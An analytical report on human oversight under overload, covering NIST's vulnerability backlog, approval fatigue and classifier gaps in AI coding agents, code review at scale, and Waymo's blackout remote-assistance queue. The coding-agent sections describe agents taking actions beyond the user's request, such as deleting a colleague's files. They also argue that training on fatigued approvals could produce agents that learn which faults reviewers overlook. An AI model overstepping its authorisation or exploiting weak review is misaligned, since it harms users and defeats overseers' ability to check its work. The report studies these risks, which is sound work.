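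These figures support some form of triage, but not every part of NIST's version. A flaw enters CISA's catalogue only after attackers have used it, which is too late for the first victims. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in remote-access software that one group of attackers was using within four days of disclosure and five more groups were using within seven days. The product-based rules can catch such a flaw earlier, but only if the product is listed. NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws.

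### Would earlier triage have been graceful degradation?

The April 2026 change was visible, and its priorities were reasonably ordered. But graceful degradation also has to be planned, and NIST made the change only after the backlog had grown for two years, with no trigger set in advance. By then, thousands of older flaws had still not been enriched, and NIST had no date for enriching them.

The same rules would have come much closer to graceful degradation if NIST had adopted them in February 2024. NIST could have announced that, until a new team was trained, its remaining analysts would enrich exploited flaws within one weekday, then flaws in critical software, and other flaws only on request. Users would have known from the start which data they had to find elsewhere. Instead, NIST promised that everything would be back to normal by September.

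That promise did damage because anyone who believed it had little reason to arrange an alternative. NIST never announced a new target date after missing the first. For at least five months in 2025, its dashboard also showed wrong figures for newly received flaws and flaws under review. When the auditors surveyed experts who had signed an open letter about the backlog, 75% said they now relied on the database less. Because these experts had already complained, the figure probably overstates the loss of trust among users in general.

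Early triage would have achieved little in the first months after the lapse, when almost nobody was working. NIST also had some reason in 2024 to expect that a full team would catch up, since analysts had generally kept pace with new flaws before the lapse. Because it was uncertain whether they would, a temporary triage rule with an end condition would have made sense. For example, NIST could have gone back to reviewing everything once analysts had completed more flaws than arrived for three months in a row.

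The refund desk could write such a rule before it needs one. If arrivals exceed 95% of capacity for two weeks, reviewers take large and suspicious refunds first, within one day, and the agent stops accepting a fixed share of routine requests, with a notice to customers. The desk leaves this mode only when the load has stayed below 85% for a month, because a team that returned to normal at 94% would soon have to restrict requests again.

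### NIST's replies and its plans for automation

NIST received the draft audit on 2 April, announced its new rules on 15 April and sent its formal reply on 23 April. It agreed with all six recommendations, including a strategic plan, a target date for clearing the backlog and coordination with CISA. Its lawyers nevertheless rejected the report as incomplete and unfair. They argued that it left out NIST's legal duties and wrongly compared the database with CISA's programme, which had fewer obligations and had been started in an area that was already NIST's responsibility. The Office of Inspector General added some legal background but kept its findings, noting that the laws NIST cited generally do not specify how it must run the database.

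NIST had a good case against one of the auditors' tests. To show that severity scores depend on who assigns them, the auditors had their own specialists independently score a sample of flaws. Two specialists gave identical ratings for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. But each rating consists of eight judgements, and a difference in any one counted as disagreement. If two people had a 77% chance of agreeing on each judgement, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight only 0.77⁸ ≈ 12% of the time. NIST also replied that its analysts train for months and that all their scores get a second check, neither of which this test measured.

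In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should use AI and automation to modernise the database, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Automation could raise capacity far more than hiring, but somebody would still have to check the results. When the auditors repeated their scoring test with an AI model, they found a similar level of inconsistency. If NIST hands enrichment to such models, its analysts will switch to reviewing AI output, and NIST will need to know how many reviews they can do properly in a month.

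## AI coding agents: human approval and code review under heavy volume

The vulnerability database's analysts fell behind on outside reports, but a software company can create its own backlog by giving its programmers AI agents that write code faster than anyone can read it. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, edits files, runs commands and tests the result, sometimes for hours without help.

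People check a coding agent's work at two points. While working, the agent pauses before certain actions and shows the user a permission prompt to approve or reject. When it has finished, the code usually goes to a colleague as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other programmers can read and comment on before merging them into the product. The prompts guard against damage along the way, such as deleted files, and the code review should stop faulty code from reaching customers.

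### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A long task can produce dozens of prompts, most of them for harmless commands, and people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 the company launched an automatic alternative called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of prompts.

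That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would approve 95% of prompts if 95% were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. By then users were approving 97% of prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the gap at least shows that the same users can reject what Claude Code proposes.

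Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

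Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but even fresh testers missed the command about five times out of six. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic ran the comparison while preparing to make auto mode the default. Approval prompts are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever commands the script contains.

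People do better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action, described in plain language, blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. They answered fewer prompts than many of Anthropic's testers and encountered unwanted actions far more often, so plain language may not fully explain the result.

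In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to people for approval. They blocked 54% of the unwanted actions. Answering ten prompts instead of 18 did not make them stricter about those actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, mostly because they approved them when the assistant asked.

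### Automatic approval of routine actions

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has already allowed by a narrow rule. The second contains edits to files inside the project, which programmers can see and undo later. Actions in both tiers go ahead without a check. Everything else, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

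The classifier works in two stages, in which a quick filter blocks anything doubtful and a slower check then reviews what was blocked. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, it raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

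If three of the agent's actions in a row are blocked, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If nobody is there, the program shuts down. Most human review queues don't have a trigger with two fallback states.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of automatic approval in three products, using tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Claude Code allowed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, Qwen Code 28 of 35 and OpenAI's Codex 78 of 84. None of the three blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

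Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without specifying whose files it may delete, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well. When the researchers added the missing rules, the share of these actions that the products allowed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products also blocked fewer permitted actions. Switching to a stronger model had not produced a comparable improvement.

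The researchers derived the added rules from the answer key, so a real team would probably leave some out. But the result is still a good reason to write down limits that experienced staff take for granted. For example, a refund desk that lets software approve small refunds should tell it about household accounts before the reviewer who knows about them resigns.

The tests support automating routine approvals, where people perform poorly and the software is at least consistent, but not risky ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The comparison with its testers involved single, obviously dangerous commands, so it doesn't justify replacing departed safety staff with AI.

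### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The second human check comes after the code is written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

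The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. Applying the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests at the start gives roughly this picture:

| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
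| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 39% to 21%. Careful review therefore grew more slowly than the volume of pull requests. The number that no person reviewed became about nine times as large. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

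The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and handled the extra load by clicking "approve". Comments are only a rough sign of care, though, since a reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say.

Review also became slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This includes waiting time, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and about 73 or more in 2026.

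This did not show in the same measure for all merged pull requests, which fell in early 2026 after a peak of about 66 hours. He and colleagues found that review had not recovered its earlier speed and that more work was bypassing it. A manager who watched only delivery times would have thought the problem was being solved, which is how silent degradation usually appears to managers. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside those for output.

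### What the reversion rate can and cannot show

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because somebody would have noticed if half the new code had been breaking things.

It is much weaker evidence that review stayed sound. The share of changes that developers later revert depends on three things:

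reversion rate = *d* × (1 − *c*) × *n*.

Here *d* is the share of changes that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty changes that review catches, and *n* is the share of the faulty changes review misses that somebody later notices and reverts. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, review catches half of those, and developers later revert 60% of the rest. The reversion rate is then 3%. If review catches only a quarter of the faulty changes and developers revert only 40% of the rest, the rate is still 3%, but the number of faulty changes that stay in the product rises from 20 to 45 per 1,000 changes.

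The second and third quantities could easily both fall, because people who read less of the code are also less likely to recognise where a problem came from. Some faults, such as security weaknesses, can stay hidden in a product for years anyway, giving nobody a reason to revert the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), based on real sessions with coding agents, reports that an automated scanner found security weaknesses in almost wholly agent-written code at about 3.8 times the rate in human-written code. The two kinds of code may come from different projects, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole difference.

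The number of reverted changes can grow even when the percentage holds steady. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of reversions per developer about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of failures, whatever their share of the total. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers checked for this and found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. They call this check coarse because they could not tell whether a later fix concerned the same code.

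### Confident while missing defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faulty code by giving 36 participants six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

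Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence in these tasks was almost as high as in the tasks where they fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or asking the agent whether its code was correct. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 the test produced evidence of the defect, which participants recognised in 30. One program, for instance, was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

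Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught, compared with 5.8 for those they missed, though part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They ran about as many checks as before but chose better ones and understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is consistent with the idea that feedback helps reviewers maintain their skills.

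A visible failure may have a similar effect, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect holds up, it could help when auto mode hands over to a human, since the person takes over just after the software has blocked several actions, though the result also suggests that the benefit would fade quickly.

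The tasks were small, the researchers had planted the defects, and most participants were intermediate programmers. Success also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall 39% is a poor basis for estimating how many faults a professional team would miss. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that a reviewer's confidence does not reliably indicate whether the review worked.

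### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think lapses like these begin a longer decline. They argue that the person who has to judge an agent's actions as they happen is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and most are fine, so people fall back on quick judgements. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge it properly, the same irony that Bainbridge saw in factories.

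Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and they may count an approval as a sign that the agent did well. But tired reviewers tend to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. Training on their approvals would favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review harder and the next round of approvals even less reliable. An agent could also learn which faults people often overlook. All of this could happen without any developer wanting careless reviewers, if training rewards approval instead of correct work.

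A developer who used the testers' answers in Anthropic's experiment as training feedback would have labelled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as good behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. But this only shows that approvals are poor evidence. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that any developer's training has produced it. A developer could also break the loop fairly easily by checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

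One of the three objections they consider is that the mental effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction between search engines and agents is a good one. The rest of their reply relies on people's own reports of losing focus and on a brain-activity study of people writing essays, neither of which measures how well anyone oversees an agent. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did adapt within a single session once somebody showed them their mistakes. Everyday users seldom get such feedback, so adaptation looks possible but unlikely to happen by itself.

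Another objection is that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that reading them takes attention reviewers are already short of. Better screen design also can't give reviewers more time or a break. This reply is convincing about explanations but less so about tools that reduce the number of decisions. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that clear written limits can prevent many bad actions before a person has to judge them.

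The last objection is that AI systems will become aligned enough with human wishes to need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws require oversight now, and that developers who train systems on tired reviewers' preferences will get systems that please tired reviewers. The legal requirement obliges companies to provide oversight but is not evidence that oversight works. The point about training is stronger because it applies even if alignment methods keep improving, as long as they depend on human ratings.

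The evidence supports half of their case. People approve bad actions and miss faulty code while feeling confident, and this gets worse during a long session. It is still unknown whether months of overseeing agents permanently weaken a reviewer's skill, as it is for the endoscopists. Experienced programmers worry about it. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 coding-agent users, of whom 12 named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review.

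### Measuring whether review works

If neither confidence nor the reversion rate shows that review is sound, a team needs other measures. Mitchell and colleagues collect several, and each compensates for a weakness in another.

The easiest measure to collect is review time relative to the complexity of the case. A reviewer who spends four minutes each on a simple double charge and a dispute between two members of a household is probably not looking closely at the dispute. *Looks Fine to Me* found that time was related to success, while typing speed, heart rate and eye movements were of little use. People who caught defects spent a larger share of their time not typing. But an expert may be fast because she is good, and any reviewer can leave a window open while doing something else.

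A team can also track its disagreement rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. A steady fall may mean that reviewers have stopped objecting or that the agent has improved, and the team can't tell which from the rate alone. Comparing the rate on easy and difficult cases, or early and late in a shift, is more informative. If the rate falls late in the shift, the reviewers have probably changed, since the agent doesn't become more reliable as the day goes on.

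Planted errors can settle the question because the team knows the right answer. They also let the team estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and reject 20 real bad cases in the same month, then about 50 bad cases probably arrived and about 30 went through. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The wide range of difficulty in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how badly this assumption can fail. A team that happened to plant easier errors one month would seem to have improved, so it should keep the mix of difficulty constant. It should also include errors that pass every automatic check, and count good cases that reviewers wrongly reject, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

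The slowest measure is a later audit, in which a second person re-examines a random sample of approved cases, ideally without seeing the first decision. Audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. When fully staffed, the refund desk has room for 16 extra reviews a day. It could use ten of them for audits, which would cover 5% of its cases. But the desk would lose this spare capacity as soon as one reviewer left, which is when it would most need the audits.

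All of these measures involve watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance, and that an employer could use the records to judge individual performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers will take longer without reading more if their bonuses depend on review time, and they will warn each other about planted errors if their bonuses depend on catching them.

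The two problems are connected, because people have much less reason to game a measure that cannot hurt them. A company can report results for the whole team, delete individual records after a short time, and respond to a falling catch rate with breaks, training or a smaller workload. A team average can hide one struggling reviewer, however. Private feedback to each reviewer would help, and *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people use it well. The team can also regularly replace its planted errors with real ones from recent audits, so that reviewers who learn to recognise the planted errors also learn to recognise the agent's actual mistakes.

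## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for human help at once

A driverless taxi that needs a person's approval may be standing in the middle of a junction, so its request is more urgent than a pull request, which can wait until tomorrow. On the evening of 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, many cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stood waiting like this. There is no sign that Waymo had just lost staff or expertise, but its cars suddenly needed far more human attention than its staff could give.

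### How a car asks for confirmation

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and nobody watches any one car continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre that may be in another country. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the answer as advice, which the software can use or reject. Remote assistants do not steer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some can make a stopped car move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that Waymo had never used this ability outside training.

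When a traffic light has no power, Waymo's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The car usually crosses without help, but sometimes it first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe. It then waits for an answer, which normally comes quickly, as Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license its service. The request is a form of escalation, and standing still is the car's fallback state.

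### The evening of 20 December

The blackout began with a fire at an electricity substation. According to Fortune, it cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but Waymo's filing describes no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling cars because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

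The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so their software could handle most dark junctions. The main problem was the backlog of requests for human help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

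Before Waymo gave its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith had listed other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or rejected the advice they received. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could make delays much longer than a shortage of staff alone would. Waymo's account makes the first two less likely, but poor sorting may well have made the shortage worse.

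### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in a summary that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled. That figure almost certainly comes from Waymo's filing, which counts 1,593 stops rather than cars. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. The state counts a stop if the car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo added that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

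Waymo also reported that in more than 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder is about 63 stops, which matches the city's figure of at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve. The 96% figure doesn't account for how long the cars were stopped, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for an hour before driving away. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

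The worst reported harm was to emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered them. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo said only that first responders had moved two of its cars, and it declined to speculate about their experience. That count leaves out any car that delayed an ambulance and then drove off.

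City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The head of the city's emergency department said trouble with the cars began almost immediately, whereas Waymo said the surge came at 5 p.m. Both could be right if the city noticed the first few blocked streets but there were too few to stand out in Waymo's totals.

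Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication. It said the surge in requests had delayed answers to both the cars and the hotline. So the hotline, which the city needed most when cars got stuck, failed for the same reason as the system it was supposed to back up.

### Why staffing for average demand failed

Suppose a taxi company has 600 cars on the road and 15 remote assistants. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a question about once an hour, and each question takes an assistant one minute to answer. So the staff receive about ten questions a minute and can answer 15. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 15 questions arrive in about one minute out of 20, and the staff soon catch up.

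Then the traffic lights fail, and every moving car needs an answer once every ten minutes. The staff now receive 60 questions a minute, four times as many as they can answer. A car that is already waiting sends no new questions, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send only 15 a minute. At that point 150 cars are moving, and

cars waiting = 600 − (15 × 10) = 450,

average wait = 450/15 = 30 minutes.

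| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with all 600 cars moving | 10 a minute | 60 a minute |
| Questions the staff can answer | 15 a minute | 15 a minute |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | About 10 | 450 |
| Average time until a car has its answer | About 1 minute | 30 minutes |

The change is also fast, with about 280 cars waiting after ten minutes and 390 after twenty. Two extra assistants would keep only 20 more cars moving.

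The staffing failed because one event caused many requests at once, so the requests were correlated. The billing fault that charged 4,000 customers twice would likewise send the refund desk many requests at once. Growth can make a company more vulnerable to such events. Independent ups and downs in requests partly cancel out in a large fleet, so it needs fewer assistants per car on an ordinary evening. With 6,000 cars, about 117 assistants would then give the same protection as 15 do for 600, whereas staffing in proportion to the fleet would take 150. But with only 117, about 80% of the larger fleet would end up waiting in a citywide blackout, compared with 75% of the smaller one.

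Operating in several cities helps because a blackout in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix, so assistants can shift to the city that needs them. Waymo had this advantage and still fell behind. It is unclear how many assistants were available to San Francisco on the evening of the blackout. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to operating cars, although two weeks earlier it had published a worldwide figure of about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

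To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know not just the exact ratio but also how often cars ask for help, both normally and during a citywide problem. In the example, the ratio is one to 40 on both evenings, but the service works on one and collapses on the other. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often their cars ask for help, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

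### Safe for one car, unsafe for hundreds

When a single self-driving car can't handle a situation, stopping is usually sensible because other drivers can steer around it. Suppose a street has two lanes, and a stopped car blocks each one 1% of the time. If the stops are independent, both lanes are blocked 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. If a blackout raises each figure to 50%, both lanes are blocked 25% of the time. When both are blocked, an ambulance cannot get through.

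In pictures from the blackout, Smith also noticed stopped robotaxis blocking one another, and pointed out that staff may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's systems handle each car separately. A company therefore has to judge the fallback state for the whole fleet. It could assume that most of its cars stop within the same half hour, then work out whether a fire engine could still pass and how long its own staff would need to clear the streets.

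When an automated car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car should fail it by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they cannot communicate with a remote assistant in time. Such a rule must also apply when the connection works but every assistant is busy. Even then, hundreds of cars may not find room at the kerb, so the company must also limit how many are on the road.

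### Stopping the service sooner

Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic. Leaving passengers in a dark city is also risky, but Waymo could have refused new trips while finishing those under way.

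The decision to suspend service may not have been entirely Waymo's. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. If that call prompted the suspension, Waymo had no working trigger for suspending service. Waymo has since added an internal alert for surges in questions about dead traffic lights. The alert should save time, but Waymo has not said publicly what number sets it off or whether staff must then reduce service. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge, whereas in the example most of the damage is done within 20 minutes.

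Suspending the service does not immediately end requests for help, because cars returning to the depot must cross the same dark junctions. Waymo sensibly told cars to park and then brought them back in waves. The company in the example could do the same by letting no more than 120 cars move at a time, which would produce 12 questions a minute for its 15 assistants. This is load shedding, as when aviation authorities cut flights to match the number of controllers.

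### Fewer questions, or one check fewer?

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of questions. Chinmay Jain of Waymo told the hearing that staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, this would bring demand back to ten questions a minute without hiring anyone.

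It also gives the software more freedom when conditions are unusual and people are overloaded, like raising the refund agent's limit to shorten the queue. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The checks create more work for staff as the fleet grows, but that isn't evidence that the cars no longer need them.

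A record of how often remote assistants disagreed with the software would be better evidence, but Waymo did not give this figure in its statements about the blackout. If assistants confirmed the software's plan 9,999 times out of 10,000, the check added little except delay, which had just held up an ambulance. But removing the check would be reckless if they stopped the car one time in 50.

The 7,000 crossings cannot replace it. Waymo reported the number of successful crossings but not the number of attempts, and did not say how many of them a person had confirmed. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without an accident would show only, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about one in 2,300 crossings.

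Human confirmation can also introduce mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software could in principle have rejected that information, but it didn't. Removing a confirmation may therefore prevent some errors while allowing others.

Marking a whole area creates a new risk, because the cars' errors can now come all at once, as their requests did. If the software misjudges an unusual kind of junction, every car in the area may make the same mistake, with nobody checking each decision. Waymo could guard against this by still sending staff a random one in 20 of the questions that cars would previously have sent, without making the cars wait for an answer. In the example, that would add two or three questions a minute, which the staff could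 handle. If staff began to disagree with the software more often, Waymo could bring back confirmations and take enough cars off the road for staff to keep up.

### Triage, training and extra staff

Waymo has also set up a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. Triage at the vulnerability database changed which cases waited but didn't add capacity. It can help more on a street, where freeing one car may release several behind it, so the order should depend on what a car is blocking as well as how long it has waited.

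Training is a weaker remedy for this failure. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but the company and the city agree that first responders already move too many of the cars. Training hotline workers better also does little for callers who cannot get through. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, wanted Waymo to have a much larger workforce on call for emergencies. The company would not say when it would increase its capacity.

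Two later incidents support preparing for fleet-wide trouble whatever its cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Special instructions for dark traffic lights would not have solved either problem, but a trigger based on the number of stuck cars would have applied to both.

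### What regulators have done

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that remote staff exist to help when the automated system fails to respond properly. She wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman called for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman also thought regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) wants regulators to judge the car and its remote assistant together. This makes sense when the car may stand in the road until the assistant answers.

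Waymo replied in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the Public Utilities Commission needed to address in its new rules. It also opposed a fixed response time for customer support, because staffing needs change as a fleet grows and the software improves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret at a conference with the commission earlier that month. Waymo released its count of stops three weeks later.

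The other state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that are relevant to the blackout. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised cars. Remote staff must meet new licence and training standards. The DMV was already working on rules for remote staff when the blackout happened, so not all of the rules were a response to it, and some take effect later than others. The announcement mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for a remote assistant, although that delay started the trouble.

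The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. It said the senator planned a bill covering where remote assistants work, their qualifications, the delay in their connection to the car, and what companies must report. The reporting requirements would have been the most useful of these in San Francisco. Waymo's connection to its overseas staff is about a tenth of a second slower than its connection to U.S. staff, which cannot explain waits of several minutes. In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

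That month Lurie also asked the state for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents, and for a working manual override. His letter cited reports that the existing override had failed on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Smith told ABC7 that keeping the cars away from major events could work for a while but not permanently, because hospital staff and night workers will still need to travel during them.

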